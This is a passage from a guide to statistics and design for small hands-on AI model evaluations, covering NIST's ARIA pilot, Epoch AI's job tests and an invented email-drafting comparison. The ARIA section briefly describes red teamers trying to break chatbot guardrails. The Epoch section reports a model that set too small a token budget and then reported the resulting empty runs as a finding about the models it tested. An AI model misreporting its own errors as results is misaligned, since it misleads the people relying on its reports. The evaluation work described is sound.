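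Giving both models the same prompts makes a comparison much more sensitive. Suppose the old version of a model drops a detail from 18 of 120 letters and the new version from 10. If each version received different letters, the difference is unconvincing (p ≈ 0.11). If they received the same letters and both failed on eight of them, then ten letters went wrong only with the old version and two only with the new one, and a sign test on those 12 gives p ≈ 0.04. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) reports that pairing can allow a test to detect differences several times smaller.

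### When 100 trials are worth 21

All these calculations assume independent trials, but trials in hands-on tests are rarely independent. If five testers try 20 prompts each, the 100 trials come from only five people. One tester may write vague prompts and another may score harshly, and each habit can affect all 20 of that tester's results.

The usual correction is to divide the number of trials by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r. The number of trials per tester is m, and r is the within-tester correlation, which is the share of the variation in results that comes from differences between testers. With m = 20 and r = 0.2, the design effect is 4.8, so the 100 trials give about as much information as 21 independent ones.

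| Testers | Prompts each | Total trials | Design effect | Equivalent independent trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20 | 100 | 4.8 | 21 |
| 5 | 40 | 200 | 8.8 | 23 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 2.8 | 36 |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 1.8 | 56 |

Doubling the work of the same five testers adds almost no evidence, and no amount of extra work would bring them above 25. If all five use the same 20 prompts, the evidence is even weaker, because the results share prompts as well as testers.

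Prompts that come from a common source can give a less precise score than the same number of independent prompts. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) compared sets of 100 arithmetic word problems. When each problem came from a different template, the standard deviation of the model's score across sets was 2.7 percentage points. When each set had ten variants of each of ten templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points, and ordinary 95% intervals contained the true score only 51% of the time.

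The value of r depends heavily on the kind of source. It was about 0.74 for variants of one template but only 0.04 for programming tasks from the same code repository. Results from a test with few testers or sources don't give a good estimate of r, so Qiu recommends taking it from a pilot or earlier evaluations. Results from ten earlier coding systems were usually enough to predict how much the spread for a typical new system would widen if the tasks were concentrated. But the simple formula was off by 13% to 21% on the word problems because it didn't account for drawing a large share of a small pool of templates.

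### Prompts, repeats or testers

Running one prompt many times has the same drawback. If repeated answers to a prompt have a correlation of 0.5, running 20 prompts five times each provides only as much information as about 33 independent trials, compared with 100 for running 100 prompts once each. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) cites similar findings from search engine research that covering more topics can improve comparisons without more assessment work.

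Adding a new prompt usually takes more work than rerunning an old one, because someone has to find it, remove names and prepare the source documents. If preparing a prompt takes c times as much work as running and scoring one answer, the most efficient number of runs per prompt is roughly √(c(1 − r)/r), where r is the correlation between scores from runs of the same prompt. With r = 0.5, that is three runs if c = 9, and one if preparation takes no more work than a run.

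What a small sample can show also depends on the purpose of the test. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all similar questions. Repeats alone can make an estimate of benchmark accuracy as precise as a team likes, but they can't remove the uncertainty in generalized accuracy that comes from having chosen these questions and not others. The charity needs to estimate generalized accuracy because it cares about future letters.

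Keller and colleagues use a kind of regression called a generalized linear mixed model to separate variation between questions from variation between answers to the same question. NIST's *New Report* describes two tasks on which models averaged about 83%. On word problems about tables, models tended to get a given question consistently right or wrong. On logic questions, their answers to the same question varied more, so repeats would help more there. These regressions need more data than most hands-on tests collect, but a team can run ten pilot prompts three times each to see how much answers to the same prompt vary. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reports that, with a suitable statistical model, five runs per task gave results close to those from 80.

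As a default, the charity could run each prompt once, rerun a small random subset to measure consistency, and use what is left for more testers. Each tester should have a few prompts of their own and a few that everybody shares, so that the team can measure how much testers differ. A four-week trial by one person doesn't allow that comparison. For matters of taste, the team may need far more raters than it expects. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026), the best number of raters per item on one dataset rose from 40 to 100 when the analysis accounted for each rater's habits across items.

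### Stopping when the result looks good

A tester who checks the p-value after every few comparisons and stops when it falls below 0.05 will too often find a difference that doesn't exist. When two models are equally good, a standard test gives a false positive about 14% of the time with five evenly spaced checks and about 19% with ten, instead of 5%. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (2026) warns developers who label outputs one at a time to judge an update about this problem.

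The easiest remedy is to fix the number of comparisons in advance and ignore the score until the end. If comparisons take a lot of time or money, the team can use an anytime-valid test, which lets it stop at any point. One such test works like a bet. To test the claim that the rival is better, the team starts with an imaginary £1 and stakes 40% of its current money on the rival in each decisive pair, so the money grows by 40% after a win and shrinks by 40% after a loss. If the models are equally good, the bet is fair, and the chance of ever reaching £20 is at most 5%. The team can therefore stop and accept the claim as soon as it reaches £20. After 20 pairs, 15 wins would have turned £1 into about £12, and 16 wins into about £28. A one-sided sign test with a fixed sample of 20 would have accepted the claim with 15 wins, so the team needs about one more win if it wants to be able to stop early.

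Another approach is to stop when the estimate is precise enough, whatever its value. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes software from the UK AI Security Institute that does this. In nine trial evaluations of about 2,000 planned runs each, stopping once the interval was narrow or had stopped shrinking cut the number of runs by 57% to 97% and changed the score by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. The items must be in random order, or the software might stop before reaching the hard ones.

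Stopping a test once the estimate is precise enough is risky when failures are rare, because a run of clean results also produces a narrow interval. Pilditch's software makes its stopping rule five times stricter when a model succeeds less than 1% of the time, to avoid missing a rare dangerous ability. It does not tighten the rule when a model nearly always succeeds. A team looking for rare failures should therefore count failures, instead of successes, as the event of interest, or finish the planned sample.

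### Testing many categories

If the charity compares two equally good models on ten independent categories, such as omissions, tone and length, it has up to a 40% chance of finding at least one "significant" difference at the 0.05 level. The Bonferroni correction divides 0.05 by the number of tests, so the threshold for each category becomes 0.005. With 20 decisive pairs per category, a model then needs 17 wins instead of 15.

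Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/10, the next with 0.05/9 and so on, and stops at the first p-value above its threshold. The Benjamini-Hochberg method limits the expected share of false findings among those the team reports, which suits a search for leads. The software library *evalci* (2026) applies either method to every comparison it runs, so users cannot correct only for the ones they decide to publish.

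With so little data, it is usually better to name one main comparison in advance and treat the rest as exploratory. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) corrected its main tests for multiple comparisons and reported the secondary ones as exploratory, without correction. The charity could make omissions its main comparison and treat tone as exploratory.

### Guidance for very small evaluations

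Most official guidance is for automated benchmarks. NIST sought comments on a draft guide in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in early 2026. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), from an international network of government AI institutes, advises evaluators to use varied test items, work out how many they need, and balance items and repeats against the budget. It explicitly excludes expert assessments and studies of whether AI helps people with their work, which are closer to hands-on testing.

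*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) addresses evaluations with fewer than 100 items. Arawjo's software automatically chooses a suitable interval or test and reports no statistics below 15 items. That cut-off is partly a judgement call, because an exact interval for ten trials is still valid, though very wide.

Arawjo warns most strongly against running statistical tests directly on a judge model's scores. If a judge model scores longer letters slightly higher, the wordier model will look better, and adding more letters will make the false result look more certain. High agreement with human raters doesn't rule this out. In Arawjo's simulations, the risk of a false positive for numerical scores was often highest when agreement was "almost perfect". The remedy is to have people score a random subset of at least 15 items, use those scores to estimate the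 judge's bias, and correct the result for it.

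## Combining the methods in one test

In November 2025 NIST reported on a pilot that tested chatbots in three ways. Scripts sent them fixed prompts, some testers tried to make them misbehave, and other testers used them normally. The three methods sometimes produced very different results for the same chatbot, so anyone who combines them has to decide how to handle disagreements.

### NIST's ARIA pilot

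The pilot was part of the Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme. Five organisations submitted seven applications, according to *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025). Each application attempted one or more of three scenarios. It had to discuss a series without giving away later episodes in TV Spoilers, respect the user's diet in Meal Planner, and give factual travel advice in Pathfinder. NIST chose these tasks as harmless stand-ins for riskier ones. For example, getting a chatbot to reveal a plot twist stands in for getting it to reveal personal data.

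NIST (2025) published the prompts and instructions. Each script had three to eight prompts. In the TV script, testers ask for the plot of *Friends* without spoilers past a certain episode, then ask who Monica's love interests are.

The adversarial testers, or red teamers, were told to "break" each application's guardrails, the rules about what it may tell the user. An application could fail by releasing prohibited information or by withholding permitted information, so it could not pass by refusing every request. In Pathfinder, for example, a red teamer might try to get driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu.

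The ordinary users, whom NIST calls field testers, started with a conversation about any topic they liked. They then asked about a series, a meal or a trip of their own, and stopped when they felt they had the information they needed. This procedure keeps much of the freedom of informal hands-on testing.

Afterwards, field testers rated the information on seven-point scales for qualities such as helpfulness, accuracy and completeness. They also said how likely they were to cook the meal or take the trip, and why. Red teamers reported how many attacks they had tried, how many had worked, and whether it was obvious when an attack worked. The last answer helps a reader judge the number of reported successes, which is unreliable if red teamers couldn't tell when an attack had worked.

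In *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) proposed two measures of what happened in ordinary use, one from the tester's questionnaire and one from trained assessors' labels on the log. The assessors can catch failures that the tester never noticed, like the frozen screens in Shome and colleagues' sessions.

### Guardrail judgments before and after calibration

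*The Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Program Evaluation Design Document* (Schwartz, Waters et al., 2024) explains that annotators treat conversations from all three kinds of testing the same way so that differences between them stand out. Seven annotators made 1,582 annotations on 508 conversations. Coverage was uneven, with four annotators making 964 annotations about risk and two making only 62 about how the conversations unfolded.

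The risk annotations included a question about whether the application had violated a guardrail. NIST gives the answers before and after calibration:

| Did the application violate a guardrail? | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 185 | 49 |
| No | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | 0 |
| No determination, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | 0 |
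| Total | 964 | 267 |

Calibration usually means that annotators compare how they applied the rules and settle their differences. Amironesei's *The Role of Annotation in ARIA* describes a similar plan, in which annotators apply the coding scheme, give feedback to refine the process, and then have a second reviewer check the quality of their work. The annotators had plenty to settle about what counted as a violation. For example, someone looking for leaked spoilers could easily miss a violation in which the chatbot refused to discuss an episode it was allowed to discuss.

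Before calibration, more than a third of the judgments were neither yes nor no. Afterwards, all of them were one or the other, and the share of yes answers among the yes-or-no judgments had fallen from 29% to 18%. The annotators may have been too strict at first, but the fall may also partly reflect which conversations were covered, since there are only 267 calibrated judgments for 508 conversations. A table that followed the same conversations through calibration and counted the changes from yes to no and from no to yes would settle the question. A small team can easily make one if it saves its original codes.

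### One meal planner, three verdicts

NIST combined the labels and questionnaires in a "measurement tree", which Greenberg, Hall and colleagues (2025) describe in *Branching Out*. They first convert every answer and label to a scale from 0 to 10, where 10 is the highest risk. They then summarise the responses to each question and combine these summaries into one score from the annotators and one from the testers. The score for each kind of testing is the average of those two, except that scripted tests have only an annotators' score because no human tester filled in a questionnaire. The application's overall score is the highest of its three testing scores.

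They published trees for three applications, using 196 annotated sessions and questionnaires from 19 field testers and 51 red teamers. NIST warns against comparing the columns below, because each column covers a different application doing a different task.

| | Travel planner | TV guide | Meal planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted prompts: annotators | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming: annotators | 3.52 | 3.75 | 3.74 |
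| Red teaming: testers | 2.24 | 3.34 | 3.05 |
| Ordinary use: annotators | 3.06 | 3.58 | 3.56 |
| Ordinary use: testers | 1.67 | 5.00 | 2.03 |
| Overall score | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

The meal planner did badly on the script, but its users were fairly happy. Greenberg and colleagues offer three possible reasons. Users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, the model may handle automated prompts poorly, or the script may not resemble how people plan meals.

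The script is odd. It includes requests for Fourth of July hamburgers and hot dogs for a vegetarian, for someone with coeliac disease, and "the more raw, the better". It also sends lines like "Ok, thanks" and "Actually, this is what I meant" regardless of the application's last reply. In an example from Amironesei's slides, a meal planner responds with questions about how many people are eating and whether anyone has allergies. A person would answer and probably get a decent plan, but a script would send its next line. Replaying one conversation's follow-ups to another model causes the same problem.

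The scripted result still matters because a meal planner could seriously hurt someone by mishandling raw meat or nut allergies, and 19 ordinary users might never bring up these topics. Greenberg and colleagues say the high scores came from small samples, so the sensible next step is to read those few transcripts.

Annotators and testers also disagreed about ordinary use, with scores of 3.56 and 2.03 respectively. Some of that gap arose because they answered different questions. Only annotators judged whether answers contained superfluous information, and all three applications scored about 7.4 on that question. Without it, the annotators' average for the meal planner would be 2.92. Their next-highest score was for out-of-date information, which someone planning dinner could easily overlook.

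### What the overall score hides

The meal planner's score of 6.30 comes entirely from the script, and the TV guide's 4.29 entirely from ordinary use. A reader who saw only the overall scores wouldn't know that the meal planner needs its scripted failures checked and the TV guide has dissatisfied users. If NIST had averaged the scores from the three kinds of testing instead, the meal planner would have scored 4.16.

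Taking the highest score is a reasonable precaution because it keeps good results elsewhere from cancelling out a serious problem. But the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, and the score from the smallest sample is usually the noisiest.

The TV guide was supposed to avoid revealing spoilers, but its field testers' answers about spoilers had no effect on its overall score. The testers gave it middling ratings for helpfulness, completeness and satisfaction (5.00 each), a good one for accuracy (1.67) and the best possible one on whether it had revealed spoilers (0.0). The testers' score is the median of these five ratings, which is 5.00. If they had all strongly agreed that the guide revealed spoilers, that rating would have been 10, but the median would still have been 5.00. With the same annotator labels, the overall score would also have stayed at 4.29.

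Readers can discover this only because NIST published the component scores as well as the total. A small team should do the same, though it may not need a total. If it wants one, it should test the total by changing each important answer from best to worst and checking that the total changes.

### NIST's later documents

In the pilot, NIST decided after testing which questions would count towards which concept. Its report suggests that future evaluations could decide this at the design stage. Deciding earlier would remove an obvious opportunity to choose the questions that give a convenient result. NIST also plans to explore weighting the questions and adding measures of uncertainty.

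In September 2026 NIST published the *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, which sets out the components of an ARIA-style evaluation so that others can plan their own. NIST's *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), a draft open for comment until October, is more general. TEVV stands for test, evaluation, verification and validation. The framework has four stages, and an organisation uses it to build an assessment around its own objectives. The assessment consists of "events" and "tools", which produce data on "blocks" related to what the organisation wants to measure.

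The main change is from a test that NIST designed and ran to methods that other organisations can adapt. The methods should therefore be more useful to a company whose chatbot is unrelated to television. The company also has many more choices to make, so it has more reason to record them before it sees any results.

### Epoch AI's own work as a test

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, tests models on its own employees' jobs. It started with researcher Anson Ho, who tried to hand his tasks to AI agents, but the agents failed all of them. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job* argued for more tests like this, in which people choose tasks they do regularly, judge the results themselves and repeat the exercise as models improve.

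*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes a larger round in October 2026. It covered five categories of work, including graphic design and research project planning. Graders used a rubric listing the requirements that a human employee's work would have to meet. If a model met all of them, Epoch could safely automate the task. The leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average.

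A model that scores 65% may have met the easy requirements and missed the hard ones, so the score does not mean that it can do 65% of the job. Hong and colleagues say that Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if a person had submitted it.

In November Epoch tested six models, including newer versions of both leaders. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none met the employee standard. The six included Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, the top two models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. A high rank on the index shows that a model does better than others on benchmarks, but not that its work is good enough to use.

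Grading by hand also showed what was wrong with the work. In the October round, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment and gave the models it was testing too small a token budget (a limit on how much text they could produce), so 22% of the runs returned no answer. GPT-6 Astra then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's style but produced a chart so crowded that it was hard to read, while Epoch's designer made a clean, simple one.

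Hong and colleagues describe rubrics for the October round but no blinding. Epoch's graders may well have had favourites from daily use, and they could probably recognise a colleague's chart. Removing the models' names would have taken very little effort.

The choice of tasks is a bigger problem. In October, Epoch dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step. Dropping solved tasks keeps the test hard, but it also makes it likely that every model will fail the remaining tasks. An estimate of how much of Epoch's work AI can do would have to include the retired task.

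### An invented example: choosing a model for customer emails

In this invented example, an online furniture shop wants a model to draft replies to customers' emails, and four people from customer service have to choose between Model A and Model B. The models cost about the same, and the shop uses neither yet.

Two of the team's four members, the explorers, use both models openly for the first few weeks. The other two, the raters, don't use either model until the final comparison. Someone who has spent two weeks with a model will probably recognise its writing, so if everyone explored, nobody would be left to rate the models blind.

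The explorers begin with four one-hour think-aloud sessions. Each explorer tries both models while the other facilitates, and they try the models in opposite orders. In one session, Model B drafts a reply offering a free return to a customer with a wobbly table, and the explorer mutters, "We don't do free returns."

They then keep a diary for ten working days. Each explorer shuffles ten cards to decide which model to use on which day, with five days for each, and records six emails a day. That makes 120 entries, 60 per model. Afterwards they remove the models' names, code each other's logs into six categories and check their agreement on a shared batch:

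| First failure in the draft | Model A, 60 emails | Model B, 60 emails |
|---|---|---|
| Ignored one of the customer's questions | 9 | 4 |
| Wrong tone | 6 | 3 |
| Left out what happens next | 4 | 3 |
| Much too long | 3 | 4 |
| Wrong name, date or amount | 2 | 2 |
| Promised something the shop doesn't offer | 1 | 3 |
| Any of these | 25 | 19 |

Model B looks better overall, but it may be too generous with the shop's money. Both ideas still need testing, because the counts come from two people who knew which model they were using. The team decides that the main question for the confirmatory test will be which model's drafts the raters prefer. The team will also count unapproved promises and report them separately.

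One explorer, acting as coordinator, draws 60 new emails at random from the three months before the diary began, plus ten more for practice. After the practice round, the team freezes the prompts, model versions, settings and rules, and posts a hash of the plan. Both models get the same system prompt, which includes the returns policy.

Before the raters start, the second explorer, who doesn't have the key, will check all 120 drafts against the shop's policy. Both raters will then judge every pair. A draft wins if at least one rater prefers it and neither prefers the other draft, so opposite choices count as a tie.

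Model B wins 34 pairs, loses 18 and ties 8. Without the ties, it wins 65%, with a 95% interval of about 52% to 77%. A sign test gives p ≈ 0.04. The raters then guess which model wrote which draft. The better guesser gets 36 of 60 right, which is not clear evidence that the blinding failed, because random guessing would give a score at least that far from 30 about 15% of the time.

### What the team may conclude

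The team may conclude that, with these versions and settings, people like these two raters probably prefer Model B's drafts for emails like the shop's recent ones. That is enough reason to pick B, since the team has to pick one and the prices are similar.

The team can't conclude that B is much better. The true preference for B could be as low as 52%, and the result is fragile because moving just one of B's 34 wins to A would raise the p-value to 0.07. Even if people prefer B in 65% of decisive pairs, a test of this size would give B 34 or more wins only about half the time. If the shop already used A and switching would take a month of work, the team would need stronger evidence.

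The test also can't show that customers prefer B, because no customer rated anything. A follow-up could show pairs of drafts to a few dozen past customers, or at least to staff in another department who have bought furniture from the shop.

The test found too few unapproved promises to show which model makes them more often. The policy check finds them in three of B's drafts and one of A's, each for a different email. This difference is very weak evidence that B is worse (p ≈ 0.63), but it doesn't show that B is safe, because B's true rate could be anywhere from about 2% to 14%. The raters preferred B in two of the three pairs where it had made an unapproved promise, perhaps because the offers made the shop sound generous, so the preference result alone would have hidden the problem. The team should therefore require staff to check every draft for promises before sending it, whichever model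 it picks.

In the diary, B's drafts needed an average of three minutes of repair and A's needed four. This difference is worth reporting as a lead, but the team can't claim that B saves a minute per email, because the explorers timed themselves and knew which model they were using.

### What it costs

The whole test takes about 64 hours of work, or two days for each of the four people, over roughly four weeks. These rough estimates leave out the time the explorers would have spent answering the diary emails anyway.

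| Step | How the time adds up | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Agree on the question and set up logging | One hour for each of four people | 4 |
| Think-aloud sessions | Four one-hour sessions with two people, plus an hour each for notes | 12 |
| Diary | 120 entries at two minutes, plus an hour checking some against the logs | 5 |
| Failure coding | 120 logs at four minutes, plus four hours of double-coding and discussion | 12 |
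| Draw prompts and freeze the plan | Six hours removing customers' details from 70 emails, plus four on the plan and practice round | 10 |
| Generate and format the drafts | 120 drafts at a minute and a half | 3 |
| Check drafts against policy | 120 drafts at two minutes | 4 |
| Blinded comparison | 60 pairs at four minutes for each of two raters | 8 |
| Analysis and report | | 6 |
| Total | | 64 |

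Exploration and coding take up almost half of the test. A team that went straight to the blinded comparison would have had no particular reason to check for unapproved promises.

### A one-day version

If the team has only one day, it can do a smaller test in about 14 person-hours. In the morning, the explorers run one think-aloud session with each model (four person-hours, including notes), while the raters stay out of the room. The explorers then draw 20 emails, write a one-page plan and post its hash, which takes three person-hours. Generating the drafts takes one, and so does a quick policy check. The raters spend three comparing the 20 pairs, and the report takes two.

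The largest loss is the diary, because without it the team will miss any failure that takes more than a morning to appear. The team also gives up the codebook, so it can describe failures but not count them reliably. Without a practice round, the raters will probably discover halfway through that they disagree about something, such as whether a friendlier email can be longer.

The comparison becomes much weaker. If B won 13 of 20 pairs with no ties, its share would again be 65%, but the interval would run from 43% to 82%. B would need 15 wins to pass a sign test, and a model that people prefer 65% of the time would get that many only about a quarter of the time. The policy check has an 88% chance of catching a fault that affects one draft in ten, but only a 33% chance of catching one that affects one in fifty.

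This is still better than four people trying both models for an afternoon and voting. The day is most useful for ruling out a model that is clearly worse or for deciding whether the longer test is worth doing. If the result is close, the team should say so rather than add emails until one model leads.

### Reporting checklist

A report on a combined test should include the following, with "unknown" or "not done" where that is the honest answer:

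- **Decision.** What the team was choosing, how large a difference would have changed its mind, and whether anyone had a stake in the result.
- **People.** How many took part in each step, their experience with AI, what they had heard about each model, and who did more than one job.
- **Models.** Exact versions, dates, settings, system prompts and tools.
- **Exploration.** The number of sessions, diary entries and missed entries, and which hypotheses came from them.
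- **Coding.** The codebook, the full agreement table from before any discussion, and the original codes alongside the revised ones.
- **Prompts.** The population, how the team drew the sample, what it left out, and when it froze the plan.
- **Blinding.** What the raters could see, what the coordinator removed, and how well the raters guessed.
- **Main result.** Wins, losses and ties, the interval and the method behind it, and each rater's verdicts separately.
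- **Serious failures.** Every output that would have been dangerous or costly to use, including those that won their comparison.
- **Component scores.** If the report gives a single index, every score that went into it and the rule for combining them.
- **Exploratory findings.** Anything the team noticed but hadn't planned to test, under its own heading.
- **Deviations.** What changed, when, why, and whether anyone had seen results by then. Suppose one of the shop's 60 emails turns out to be a supplier's invoice, in a pair that B won. The team keeps it in the main result, as planned, and adds that without it B wins 33 to 18, with an interval of 51% to 76%.
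- **Unused data.** Practice prompts, failed runs, withheld transcripts, people who dropped out, categories the team abandoned, tasks it retired as too easy, and any earlier test of the same question. Each needs a count and a reason.
- **Access.** Where readers can find the logs, and what the team removed to protect the people in them.
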